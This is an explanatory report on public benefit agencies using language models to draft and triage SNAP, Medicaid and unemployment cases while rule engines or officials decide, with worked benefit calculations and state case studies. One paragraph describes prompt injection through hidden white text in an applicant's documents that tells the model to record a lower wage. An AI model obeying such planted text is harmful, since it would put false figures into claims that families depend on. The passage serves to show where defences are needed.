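# Language models that draft and triage benefit cases while rules or officials decide

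## What does it mean to confine a language model to drafting and triage?

Public agencies decide many claims for food aid, unemployment pay and disability benefits, and some now use language models for part of the work. A language model is software that has learned patterns from large amounts of text and produces new text in reply to a request. Some agencies let the model summarise a claimant's file, draft a decision, or sort cases by urgency, type or suspected error (triage), but leave the final decision to fixed rules in software or to an official. An official here is a public employee with legal authority to grant, refuse, change or stop a benefit. This arrangement is a *containment design*, meant to put the rules or the official between the model's mistakes and the people who depend on the benefit.

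The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit, is a good worked example because its steps and arithmetic are public. States run it under federal rules. In fiscal 2025 it reached 22.6 million households a month and paid each an average of $353.43, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026).

### One claim, from application to appeal

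Suppose a family of four applies. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Office operations and application processing* (2018) lets them file with just a name, an address and a signature, and provide the rest later. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees the program, tells applicants to expect an answer within 30 days of filing in most cases, or benefits within 7 days if the household has almost no money. The family sends in pay stubs and a lease, which somebody has to read. An eligibility worker must also interview a member of the household, as USDA's *Regulatory Basis for Interviews* sets out.

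Establishing the facts of a case takes more than reading documents. People who live together generally count as one household if they customarily buy food and prepare meals together, which pay stubs don't show. The federal regulation also distinguishes between refusing an interview and missing one. Only refusal justifies a denial for non-cooperation, so someone has to judge which happened.

Once the facts are settled, applying the rules is mostly arithmetic. In USDA's own example, which uses amounts for the year to September 2026, a family earns $1,500 a month and receives $550 in Social Security. Its gross income of $2,050 is under the limit of $3,483. Subtracting 20% of earnings ($300), a standard deduction ($223) and the cost of dependent care ($362) leaves $1,165. Shelter costs are deductible only above half of that figure ($582.50), so the family's housing costs of $700 reduce its income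 by another $117.50. This leaves a net income of $1,047.50, which is also under the limit for net income. The family is expected to spend 30% of its net income on food, or $315 after rounding up. The program pays the difference between that and the maximum benefit of $994, so the family gets $679 a month.

The state then certifies the household, sends a notice and loads the money onto a payment card. In California, counties must explain the legal basis of each approval, denial, reduction or termination in a Notice of Action. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses these notices to test whether agencies' explanations match the law. A family that disagrees has 90 days to ask for a fair hearing before an official.

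A containment design divides those steps roughly as follows.

| Step | Open to the language model | Reserved for rules or an official |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Answer general questions; sort applications | Register the application and its filing date |
| Reading documents | Transcribe, translate, summarise | Settle doubts about what a document shows |
| Establishing facts | Propose a value and point to its source; flag contradictions | Accept the value as fact; judge credibility |
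| Applying rules | Find the relevant rule; suggest how it applies | Determine eligibility and amount |
| Deciding | Draft the decision | Grant, refuse, change or stop the benefit |
| Notifying | Draft the letter | Fix the outcome and the legal reasons |
| Appeal | Summarise the record; draft a ruling | Hear the claimant and rule |

Federal guidance already makes a similar distinction between preparing a case and deciding it. USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) describes a bot in Georgia that may "prepare, but not certify" some renewals. It fills in the family's information and flags mismatches, and a civil servant reviews the case and recertifies the household. The bot follows fixed instructions and does not use a language model. States must get federal approval before they use AI, and their requests must describe how they will audit individual actions when someone appeals.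 The same memo accepts bots in Illinois and New Mexico that process periodic reports by themselves when the household reports no change. Federal policy therefore doesn't require a person to act in every case, and it more readily allows predictable software to complete simple ones.

### How a language model differs from a rule engine

A language model writes text one short fragment at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one, adds it and repeats. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the training text, and later rounds reward answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. The method works as well as it does because true statements are often the probable ones, but it doesn't require the model to check whether a sentence is true before producing it.

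Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models that hallucinate to students who guess on a hard exam. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" always earns nothing. Models trained and graded this way learn to guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses this explanation alongside two others: a mathematical argument that no language model can avoid false statements on every possible input, and the tendency of human raters to reward answers that agree with them. It also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty, so an agency can reasonably ask a model to mark the readings it is unsure of, but can't assume it will mark every wrong one. A model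 may report a believable wage from a blurred pay stub as confidently as it would from a clear one.

A rule engine is software that applies written eligibility rules, so the same inputs always give the same result. USDA (2024) lists simpler tools of this kind as automation that is not AI, such as a form that skips irrelevant questions using logic a person wrote. Given the family's figures, a rule engine returns $679 every time, and an auditor can follow each subtraction. However, it cannot read the lease, and its results can be consistently wrong. The standard deduction for a family of four rose from $223 to $229 in October 2026, and an engine that nobody updated would keep using the old figure for every such family.

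A language model could also be asked to apply the rules. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested this in *Confidently Wrong*, using nested exceptions, where a requirement holds unless a condition applies, and a further condition can override that one. Their company, Aethis, sells a rule engine, so they have an interest in the result. In March 2026 the model Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on spacecraft crew. They reran the seven failures ten times each and got no correct answers. By April most of those failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. Another model, GPT-5.4, went from 96.6% to 100% on insurance cases, also without a change of name, and at one setting it matched the engine on a harder set of 20 cases.

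The drift is a better argument for a rule engine than the error rates are, because an agency needs to know that the model it is using is still the one it approved. The accuracy gap between models and the engine keeps shrinking, and the engine's perfect score on the company's own benchmark means little because the engine was executing the formal rules that defined the right answers. It did also beat three leading models on 949 outside legal test cases.

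### When a rule engine decides

One way to confine a language model is to have it prepare the inputs while a rule engine produces the result. *PeerCoPilot* (2025), an assistant for behavioral health organisations, is a small example. GPT-4 extracts a person's age, monthly income and savings from a description. Formulas that the developers translated by hand from government websites then assess which benefits the person is likely to qualify for. The output is advice to a support worker and has no legal force, but a benefit agency could design its own software the same way.

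The delicate step is turning the text of a document into facts. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, describe a way to check it. The model must report each fact with a word-for-word quotation, an ordinary program confirms that the quotation occurs in the document, and a rule accepts the fact only if that kind of document can establish it. This stops invented quotations but, as they acknowledge, a plausible wrong value can still pass every check. Suppose the family's lease also mentions last year's housing cost of $500. If the model quotes that line, the quotation is genuine, but the family loses its shelter deduction. The engine then correctly calculates a benefit of $644 from the wrong housing cost, when the family should get $679.

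Their measurements show mixed gains from pairing a model with rules. On a collection of 376 contract documents, a model alone correctly answered single questions and four-step reasoning chains. When asked for complete lists, it got none of six exactly right at a low-effort setting, while the model and rules together answered ten questions out of ten. An individual benefit claim looks more like a single question than a list, so the stronger reasons to keep the rules engine for claims are that its results are repeatable and a person can trace them.

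### When an official decides

Other questions are hard to settle by calculation, such as whether a worker had a good reason to quit or whether a claimant's account is credible. For these, the model prepares a summary or a draft and an official decides. Nevada's tool, for example, drafts rulings for unemployment appeals referees. The official's approval, or *sign-off*, turns the draft into a decision with legal effect.

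A language model can do much of the work on a benefit case even when an official must sign the decision. *The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) ranks possible uses in unemployment insurance by their likely influence on the outcome. Text recognition is near the low end, followed by summaries and translation, error checks on draft decisions, and grouping cases to set the order in which officials take them. Fraud flags and preliminary decisions are near the high end, and full automation comes last. Confining a model to drafting and triage rules out only full automation by the model. The official who decides a case may therefore start with just a tidied document, or with a finished refusal that already proposes the outcome.

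Many systems combine the two versions. A model extracts the income, a rule engine computes the amount, an official signs, and the model drafts the letter. Each part can hide a fault in another; for example, an official who sees a correctly calculated $644 has little reason to go back and check the lease.

### Blast radius, and the case for containment

The *blast radius* of an error is the number of people and the amount of money it can affect before someone stops it. Suppose one worker misreads the shelter rule and decides 200 cases a month, a tenth of which depend on that rule. That worker makes 20 wrong decisions a month. A colleague probably reads the rule correctly, and the difference may come out in a supervisor's review or at a hearing. If a system that handles 100,000 cases a month misreads the same rule, it produces 10,000 wrong results, and at $35 each the monthly loss is $350,000.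 This is a systematic error, meaning one fault that repeats in every case of the same kind, so there are no correct results in similar cases to reveal it.

The contrast isn't absolute, since a bad training manual can mislead a whole office of clerks. The danger also predates language models. Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS were automated systems that wrongly pursued large numbers of benefit recipients without using one. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) point to repeated failures of rule-based systems in Medicaid, SNAP and unemployment insurance. They argue that such failures do harm on a larger scale than human misapplication of the rules, and are harder to trace, contest and repair. Handing the decision to a rule engine therefore keeps the model from deciding, but an error in the engine can also harm many people.

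The case for this design starts with the failures of the existing process. Martin and colleagues report that 97% of unemployment claims were paid on time before the COVID-19 pandemic, but fewer than 60% were when applications surged. Nearly half of SNAP denials in 2022 either rested on an incorrect human decision or lacked proper notice. Such failures harm families waiting for food money even when no AI is involved. A model that summarizes a long file in a page gives the official more time for the interview or a disputed fact. Because the model has no legal authority, its mistakes should harm nobody unless an official adopts them, and when many officials use it, any of them may notice a repeated fault and report it. Martin and colleagues conclude that scrutiny should rise with a system's autonomy, and that heavy procedure for every minor use would prolong the present delays.

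### The objection that sign-off becomes a formality

This arrangement depends on officials examining what they sign. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, reviewing earlier research, report that people often do this, and that even trained users struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm's advice is. Automation bias turns sign-off into *rubber-stamping*, which is approval without enough examination to change the outcome when the draft is wrong. The opposite fault, *underreliance*, is rejecting correct advice. It can also harm people, because an official who discards an accurate draft may replace it with a worse decision.

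Critics can argue that even diligent officials may rubber-stamp drafts. A wrong draft reads as smoothly as a right one. Much of the time the tool saves is time officials used to spend reading the file, so checking each draft thoroughly would undo the saving the agency bought it for. Each official also sees only some of the cases, so they can't easily tell when a fault in one claim is repeated in thousands of others. The worst problem is that officials now all start from the same model's drafts, which can lead them all to make the same mistake. Clerks' errors used to stay small partly because different people made different mistakes.

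How much review protects households depends on the *catch rate*, the share of the model's wrong outputs that reviewers correct before a decision takes effect. In the invented example with 10,000 wrong results, a catch rate of 90% would leave 1,000 households with a wrong decision issued in an official's name, and a rate of 10% would leave 9,000. At zero, all 10,000 would get a wrong decision, the same number as if the model had decided alone.

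## Where do benefit agencies use models this way?

Several American states now use AI in SNAP, mostly to check cases that officials have prepared or already decided rather than to draft decisions for officials to review. The software flags what looks wrong, and the official chooses whether to act on the flag. A wrong flag can lead an official to delay or cut a correct benefit, and a missing flag can make a flawed case look sound.

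States want to use these tools to lower their payment error rates. The State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)* defines the rate as overpayments plus underpayments, divided by all the benefits a state issues. Errors typically occur because the agency miscalculates an expense or the household doesn't report a change of income. Most errors are unintentional, so the rate doesn't measure fraud. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, according to Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. States are buying these tools now because a 2025 federal law will make most states with rates of 6% or more pay part of the cost of benefits.

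### Michigan's MiCARA

Michigan's SNAP payment error rate rose from 9.53% in fiscal 2024 to 9.89% in fiscal 2025, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*. One of the state's responses is the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which uses AI and rule-based indicators to check cases for errors and inconsistencies before a specialist approves them.

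David Knezek, chief operating officer of Michigan's health and human services department, told state senators in March 2026 that the tool helps employees go through a case line by line before any money goes out (States Newsroom, *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, 2026). Staff working by hand can review only a small number of cases. The department hopes eventually to scan every case and concentrate on those most likely to contain an error. He said one- and two-person households have the most errors, while larger households have the most expensive ones. The official error rate counts dollars, so a state that wants to lower it quickly has a reason to look hardest at large households.

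Suppose the worker recorded monthly earnings of $1,500 for the family of four in the earlier example, whose benefit came to $679, but the pay stubs add up to $1,700. At the higher figure the family should get $607, so flagging the mismatch before approval would prevent an overpayment of $72 a month. But suppose the extra $200 was overtime that the employer doesn't expect to offer again. Then $1,500 was the right figure, and a specialist who accepts the flag underpays the family by $72 a month.

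Michigan says the specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision. Erin Stover, a department spokesperson, told reporters that staff use the tools to flag discrepancies. By that account, MiCARA triages cases and has no authority to deny anyone benefits.

Michigan's statements don't establish whether MiCARA contains a language model. Stover told States Newsroom that it runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform that customers can use to run generative models, including language models, or to build other kinds of machine learning, such as a classifier that scores a case without writing any text. Stover also said that the department does not use "public-facing generative AI" to process cases. This rules out pasting a claimant's file into a public chatbot, but not using a language model that the state runs privately inside its own secure system. Knezek's description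 of line-by-line reading suggests software that handles text, but this is weak evidence of a language model, because fixed rules and older machine learning can also compare the entries in a case. MiCARA is best described as AI of an undisclosed type combined with rules.

Published results are limited. Knezek said the department had completed 17,500 of these reviews in three months. Reports usually pair that number with $150,000 in potential payment errors, but they differ on how many cases produced that sum. Blake, drawing on reporting by the news site Proof News, attributes it to all 17,500 reviews. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* reports that Knezek attributed it to about 1,500. The yield is less than $9 a case on the first account and about $100 on the second.

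If Michigan's households received the national average of about $353 a month and the state's usual error rate applied, 17,500 cases would contain roughly $610,000 in errors each month, and 1,500 cases would contain roughly $52,000. MiCARA therefore found either a quarter of the expected amount or nearly three times that amount, depending on the number of cases. The higher result is possible if staff used the tool on risky cases or counted several months of benefits for each error. Either way, these are *potential* errors, and the total doesn't show how many a specialist later confirmed.

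State officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case wrongly. Without that number, nobody outside the department can judge the tool, because even a fairly accurate one can produce mostly wrong flags when errors are uncommon. For example, if 100 of 1,000 cases contain an error, a tool that finds 80 of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 900 produces 170 flags, 90 of them wrong. If the tool looks for fraud instead, and only 10 of the 1,000 cases are fraudulent, the same accuracy gives 8 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told States Newsroom that because fraud is rare, developers have little data to learn from, and their tools make many mistakes, both missing fraud and flagging cases that have none. Knezek told the senators that MiCARA could target the cases "most likely for fraud", although the department's website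 distinguishes fraud from payment error.

The state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has asked for the missing evidence. ACLU of Michigan's *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), a letter and public records request dated July 30, seeks any test results the department required before it bought the tool, and whatever it sent to federal regulators for approval. It also asks for:

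- records of false or fabricated outputs;
- error rates for applicants who speak limited English or have incomplete documents;
- the number of reviewed applications that ended in a grant, a denial or a recalculation;
- the procedures for staff who review a flag, including whether they can see the tool's reasoning or only its output.

Specialists can sign off on a case more easily when the model gives its reason for flagging it. They can settle a flag in a minute if it points to a mismatch between the March pay stub and the recorded wage, but if the warning is only that the case looks wrong, they have to search the whole file or trust the warning.

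The letter doesn't identify any household that MiCARA has harmed. Its case rests on Michigan's earlier failure with MiDAS, general evidence of bias in AI, and the incentive in the new law, since wrongly refusing an eligible family doesn't raise the payment error rate. These are good reasons to demand the records, but they aren't evidence that the tool is inaccurate. The ACLU also questions what applicants know. Michigan tells them it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes", a phrase few people would take to mean AI.

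Michigan may already have some of the answers, because agencies must submit proposed uses of AI to a central team. The State of Michigan's *Responsible AI in action* (2026), an entry for a national award, describes a review that covers privacy, bias and human accountability and sorts proposals into "No-Fly", "High Vigilance" and "Low Risk". The team had responded to 195 proposals. The entry doesn't mention MiCARA or its tier. It credits a separate tool with making SNAP cases more accurate, but again gives no figure. That tool uses optical character recognition, which turns images of documents into text, to read papers such as pay stubs and enter the data. A person can then check the data.

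According to the same entry, Michigan makes some government decisions without human review. Its firearm registration system approves 34.5% of submissions automatically, which saves the state police about 65,000 manual reviews a year. In SNAP, however, the state needs federal approval before it uses AI to assess cases. Michigan also plans to introduce AI summaries and report generation across government over the next 12 to 18 months. If this is extended to SNAP, specialists would have machine-written text to check as well as flags.

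### Risk scores in Nevada and West Virginia

Nevada uses software from the analytics company SAS to look for errors in SNAP cases that officials have already decided. The software gives these decisions monthly risk scores. Based on SAS's description, it uses machine learning but isn't a language model. It looks for patterns in case data and doesn't summarise files or draft decisions.

Managers can rank cases by the likelihood of an error and the money at stake, for example by multiplying the two. A case with a 10% chance of a $400 error then scores 40 and ranks above one with a 50% chance of a $50 error, which scores 25. Caseworkers investigate the highest-ranked cases. They have less to rubber-stamp with a score than with a drafted refusal, because the score proposes no outcome and they still have to find the error. The score mainly affects which cases get attention, so a household that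 the state underpays may wait a long time for a review if its case scores low.

SAS reports that in the first two months, caseworkers used the scores to identify $130,000 in monthly overpayments. Nevada spent about $1 million on the system, so if those overpayments were all genuine and would have continued, they would add up to more than that in about eight months. This is a better kind of result than Michigan's because caseworkers investigated the cases before anyone counted the money. But it comes from the vendor and omits how many high-scoring cases turned out to be correct and how much the state found in underpayments.

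Nevada says that the system has not led to any wrongful denials or delayed benefits, but it has not explained how it looked for them. A family that loses benefits after a mistaken investigation may never appeal, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that there were none. State officials hope to cut the error rate by up to two percentage points, but they are also counting on a second project that continuously checks for changes in income. Even if the rate falls that far, it will be hard to tell how much the risk scores contributed.

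West Virginia has bought the same technology for nearly $900,000 and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. Officials in West Virginia, Michigan and Nevada say the software will assist caseworkers but won't replace them in deciding eligibility or benefit amounts.

### Florida and New York City

Florida has approved $4 million for machine learning to reduce its SNAP error rate. Garcia reported in *Florida may hire an AI vendor* that legislative leaders added the money on a Sunday, just before completing a deal on a state budget of about $115 billion. The full legislature was due to vote that Friday, so most members had less than a week to consider it.

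Florida's Democratic members of Congress objected after the funding was in place. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) covered their questions to Governor Ron DeSantis in August. Representative Maxwell Frost and six colleagues accepted that Florida had to act urgently on the coming costs, but called AI a "new and relatively unproven technology" for finding SNAP errors. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) goes further and calls the states' systems "untested". That is a little harsh on Nevada, where caseworkers have followed up the scores, but fair in that neither Nevada's figures nor Michigan's include a comparison group of similar cases that staff reviewed without the software.

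New York City uses AI at an earlier point. In a report carried by ArcaMax, city official Scott French said that it helps identify calculation mismatches before someone processes a food-benefit case. The purpose is again to improve the error rate. French didn't describe it as a language model, and an ordinary rule engine can find many arithmetic mismatches. AI would be more useful for finding mismatches between a number in the case and a sentence in a document.

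### Medicaid and unemployment insurance

Stricter work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, give states another reason to automate. When the requirements take effect in 2027, states will have to establish who is working, who is exempt and who has failed to send proof. Allison Buffett, a health policy analyst at the Bipartisan Policy Center, told Axios that the 2025 law behind the SNAP penalties has helped push state governments towards AI more generally. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) also reports advocates' warning that there is little evidence of safeguards.

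Some proposed designs would make it easier for workers to check a tool's output against the evidence. *AI in Medicaid*, a set of slides from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), outlines a tool that would fill in the screens of the worker's eligibility system using government databases and the documents people submit. The worker could open the source documents from the same place to check each entry. This would address a weakness of bare flags and scores, which take time to check. Workers who used to read a pay stub and type in the wage would instead see a wage already entered and decide whether to open the pay stub.

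Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, processes more than 50,000 documents a month, of over 80 types, and reports that it has automated 54% of the work. SiliconANGLE (2026) published these figures in an interview that carries a sponsorship disclosure. The 54% figure doesn't measure accuracy, since a document that the software misreads without anyone noticing would still count as automated.

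The use of language models is more obvious in unemployment insurance. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reports that Nevada's tool for drafting appeal rulings relies on a Google model. Axios lists New Hampshire as using Google's Gemini for unemployment claims.

| Tool | Kind of software | Output | Who decides | Published error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
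| Michigan, MiCARA | AI of undisclosed type, plus rules | Flags on SNAP cases before approval | Eligibility specialist | Undisclosed; $150,000 in potential payment errors flagged |
| Michigan, document reader | Optical character recognition and document AI | Data from pay stubs and other papers | Eligibility specialist | No figure; the state reports better accuracy |
| Nevada, SNAP risk scoring | Machine learning, not a language model | Monthly ranking of cases by risk | Caseworker | No wrong-flag rate; the state reports no wrongful denials |
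| West Virginia, SNAP risk scoring | Same product as Nevada | Same, once fully running | Caseworker | No results yet |
| Nevada, unemployment appeals | Google language model | Draft rulings | Appeals referee | No rate for the tool; in tests, a Gemini model got 24% of legal questions wrong |

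## If rules decide, what can the model still get wrong?

A language model that only fills in the inputs to a rule engine can still cause a family to lose its benefit. Suppose a parent with two children earns $900 every two weeks and sends in a pay stub. The model reads the stub and records the employer, the gross pay, the pay period and the date. Ordinary software checks that each entry is the right kind, for example that the pay is a positive number and the pay period is one the program recognises. The rule engine converts the wage to a monthly income, compares it with the limit and works out the benefit, and the agency sends a notice.

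SNAP calculates monthly income by multiplying wages paid every two weeks by 2.15 and weekly wages by 4.3. The gross income limit for a household of three is $2,960 until September 2027, according to USDA's *SNAP* (2026). The table shows what happens if the model records the pay period as weekly. The figures are for a family with no other income, whose only deductions are 20% of its earnings and the standard $217.

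| | Correct reading | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Wage on the stub | $900 | $900 |
| Pay period recorded | Every two weeks | Weekly |
| Multiplier | 2.15 | 4.3 |
| Gross monthly income | $1,935 | $3,870 |
| Gross income limit | $2,960 | $2,960 |
| Result | $408 a month | Refusal |

Every step after the misreading is correct. As with the misread lease, the engine produces a repeatable, traceable result from a false input. Here the record makes the refusal look sounder than it is, because it shows a real limit and correct multiplication.

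Software that checks the legal reasoning in a notice would miss the mistake too. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) had a language model turn California's SNAP regulations into formal logic. They used a solver, a program that looks for contradictions, to test the explanations in 50 appeal cases. In one case, the county had stopped a single person's benefits because their income of $2,678.41 exceeded the $2,082 limit. The solver found this explanation consistent with the law, but found a contradiction when the researchers kept the explanation and changed the outcome to "eligible". The solver gave the right answer in about 98% of tests, but reversed outcomes are easy contradictions to spot. It takes the income as given, so it would also accept a notice refusing the family of three for earning $3,870.

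The same misreading can have different effects in different states. *B-640-SNAP Income Limits*, part of Louisiana's policy manual, sets the gross limit at 200% of the poverty level, rather than 130%, for households that qualify through a link to other assistance. For three people that is about $4,554, so the false income would be under the limit. The family would still get nothing, because 30% of its supposed net income is $864, which is more than the maximum benefit of $808. A tester who looked only for wrong results on the income limit would miss this error.

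The model can also make the opposite mistake. If a parent earns $900 a week and the model records the $900 as two weeks' pay, the family gets $408 a month that it isn't entitled to. Of the two mistakes, only this one raises the state's payment error rate.

### Misread, missing and misleading documents

Banks also read pay stubs when they check a customer's finances. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) compared three fairly small models on this task. When the models read pay stubs directly, they were right 81% to 89% of the time. Preparing the image, retrieving the relevant text and giving the model tailored instructions raised the range to between 83% and 97%. With different text-recognition software, the best model's accuracy fell from 97% to 89%. Today's largest models probably do better, but even at 97%, an agency that extracts 10,000 values a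 month records about 300 wrong ones.

Some of the hardest mistakes to notice are correct numbers with the wrong label. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), which tests extraction from invoices and similar documents, gives the model separate definitions for the total before tax, the total after tax and the amount due because they are often confused. Pay stubs can cause the same problem, since they may show gross pay, take-home pay and a total for the year so far, and SNAP starts from gross pay. The model in that work also gives each value a confidence score from 0 to 100, but the score helps little when the model gives a wrong label high confidence.

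Officials may underrate this risk because transcription looks clerical. *AI-Powered SNAP Modernization*, a 2024 brief from the American Public Human Services Association, describes a USDA framework under which software that transcribes documents was not classed as inherently affecting people's rights, but could affect them without proper safeguards. Those safeguards are very important when a rule engine acts on the transcription, because one wrong word about the pay period is enough to cause a refusal.

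Missing documents cause a different problem. If the family forgets the second page of its lease and the software enters zero for the housing cost, the family may lose a deduction, and the engine can't distinguish a family that pays no rent from one whose rent is unknown. The safer design stores "not provided" as its own value and stops the case until someone asks the family for the amount.

The model may also fill in missing information itself. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a 2025 report by Georgetown University researchers, describes a case in which the collection of policy documents lacked the passage on how long Georgia certifies a household, and the model gave a wrong answer based on the text it did have. A model looking for the rent in an incomplete lease could similarly report a deposit or a late fee as the rent.

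Text in an application can also steer the model. A language model receives the agency's instructions and the applicant's documents as one stream of text, and may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Someone could hide a line in white type telling the model to record a lower wage. Honest letters can cause errors too. If an employer writes "please disregard the earlier statement," meaning a previous letter, the model might ignore a valid pay stub. Leaving the decision to a rule engine helps because the model can be limited to filling in fixed fields. Hidden text then can't make it approve an application directly, but could still make it enter a wrong number that leads the rules to approve one.

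The applicant's writing style may even affect the model's output. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports the general finding stated in its title, and its tests included eligibility questions on 50 US government benefits. An agency can reduce this risk by having the model take facts from documents instead of the applicant's account, but some facts, such as who eats together, appear only in that account.

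### Medicaid systems that failed without a language model

Some fields determine which formula applies, so a wrong entry there can do more damage than a wrong amount. Marie Noon, a former bank manager in Michigan with a rare form of arthritis, applied in August 2025 for a Medicaid program for disabled adults who work. For some people with disabilities, Medicaid is supposed to count only half of their earnings. The state refused her in September, saying she wasn't disabled and earned too much. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled* reports that the state's computer system hadn't registered her disability, so it used the wrong income formula. Her attorney, Anastassia Kolosova, says the state already had the information it needed. Noon paid hundreds of dollars for medicines before the state approved her in January 2026.

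Since 2006, the consulting firm Deloitte has operated Michigan's system under contracts worth about $768 million. At least 25 states have hired it to build or run systems that control access to Medicaid and other benefits. These systems apply coded eligibility rules, and the reporting doesn't attribute any of the failures to a language model.

In 2024, mental health providers also warned Michigan that its software was automatically enrolling people with disabilities in Plan First, which covers only services such as birth control and treatment for sexually transmitted infections. In January 2025, the state changed the system so that it can't approve Plan First until it has evaluated every other kind of coverage. This suggests that the software had been assigning people to a narrow plan before ruling out a fuller one, but the state says the change was "not to correct system errors".

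Similar failures have occurred elsewhere. Texas confirmed that its system had wrongly enrolled Lilly Livingston, a young woman with Down syndrome, in a limited women's health program, but the state disputes that her Medicaid coverage lapsed. In Florida, a new mother was notified that she would lose Medicaid three months after giving birth, although state law entitled her to twelve months of coverage. KFF Health News' *Florida’s Deloitte-Run Computer System Cut Off New Moms Entitled to Medicaid* reports that an unknown number of mothers lost coverage this way. Tennessee merged one family's record with another's while converting its data. Pradhan and Liss, in *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors*, cite a state official's legal declaration, which mentioned both the conversion rules and a worker's typing mistake.

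The number of people harmed by such faults is hard to establish. Deloitte says it found "no system anomalies causing routine denials" for people with disabilities, and Michigan says it knows of no widespread problem. Enrolment in the Michigan Medicaid category that includes people with disabilities fell by 10% over about four years, but the state attributes this partly to renewals after the pandemic and moves to other coverage, so the fall does not show how many people lost coverage through errors. The strongest evidence of a wider failure comes from Tennessee, where people on Medicaid brought a class action alleging that the system "does not reliably test for eligibility" in several disability categories. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the state had violated federal law and the Constitution. Deloitte was not a defendant in the case.

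These cases also show that an official offers little protection when the software has already sorted the case. Noon said the state workers she called knew nothing about the program she had applied for. An official who has never heard of a program won't notice that the engine failed to test for it.

### When a model translates policy into code

States now have to change many of these rules quickly. Days after the 2025 law on Medicaid and SNAP passed, Kentucky began changing its Deloitte-run system and approved the first $1.6 million of work as an emergency, according to KFF Health News' *States Pay Deloitte, Others Millions To Comply With Trump Law*. A language model that turned policy text into code could save weeks, and the finished rule engine would contain no model. But if the model misread a rule, the error would remain in the code and affect everyone the rule covers.

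The Georgetown researchers tested the idea in experiments they finished in early 2025, mostly with GPT-4o, which is now well out of date. They first gave it official policy manuals and asked for summaries. For Georgia's SNAP rules, its answers scored 85% for accuracy but only 35% for completeness. The worst answer listed being between 53 and 59 years old as the first requirement for getting SNAP, apparently because the model had mistaken a passage about work requirements for the general eligibility rules. Incomplete answers are a serious problem here because the missing detail is often an exemption that would keep someone on the program.

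Next they gave the model a fixed template of rules to fill in for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Working from memory, it got none of the income or asset limits right. When software found the relevant passages in the state manuals and gave them to the model, it filled in all but a few categories correctly. The exceptions included deductions in Pennsylvania and the monthly allotment in Texas. The limits change every year, so no agency should let a model supply them from memory.

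Writing working code was harder. The researchers gave the model a passage from Georgia's manual and asked for a program to decide who must register for work. They tried three approaches:

- With a short request, the model produced a program that crashed because it relied on an applicant's school status without ever asking for it.
- With detailed instructions, it wrote more consistent code that was partly correct.
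- When it first wrote a summary, then an outline, then code, mistakes accumulated. The summary left out exemptions for people aged 51 to 59 who were medically unfit or caring for a child under six. The outline exempted every caretaker without checking whom they cared for. The final program didn't run.

The crash is less worrying than a wrong result would be, because a program that stops can't refuse anybody. If a programmer had repaired the last version just enough to run, it could have required exempt people to register and excused people who weren't exempt. The experiment covered one rule in one state and had no test cases written by policy experts, so it is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes to look for than of how often they occur.

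Newer models are much better at coding, but they still make mistakes about benefit policy. On Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests how well models help people navigate SNAP, the leading model in October 2026 scored 76.93%. The test doesn't cover code, but a model that answers a policy question wrong could also misread that policy when it writes a program. All Tech Is Human's *The Missing Ingredient in Government AI* argues that agencies run their own evaluations with no way to compare results, and the Vals AI test only partly fills that gap.

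Checking whether translated code is right is also hard. Usually someone reads the law, writes down the expected answers and checks the program against them. If that person misreads the law and the program contains the same error, the program passes. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, avoided this by using 10,901 annual disclosures in which Korean companies stated whether they counted as small or medium-sized. Bae's own version of the rules agreed with the disclosures 83% to 86% of the time at first. Adding a transitional provision, which let some firms keep their old status until March 2018, raised this to between 89% and 90%. The provision appears in the notes at the end of an amending decree, so a person or a model could easily miss it.

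Four language models also wrote versions of the rules. Giving the models the right provisions appeared to help less when Bae graded the results against company records than against Bae's own reading of the law, partly because of how the comparison worked. Companies can misreport their status, so the records aren't a perfect answer key either. For SNAP, an agency could grade against cases that hearing officers have already decided, if it kept the date of each one. The dates matter because the law changes. In a comparison using US income tax, applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half the returns.

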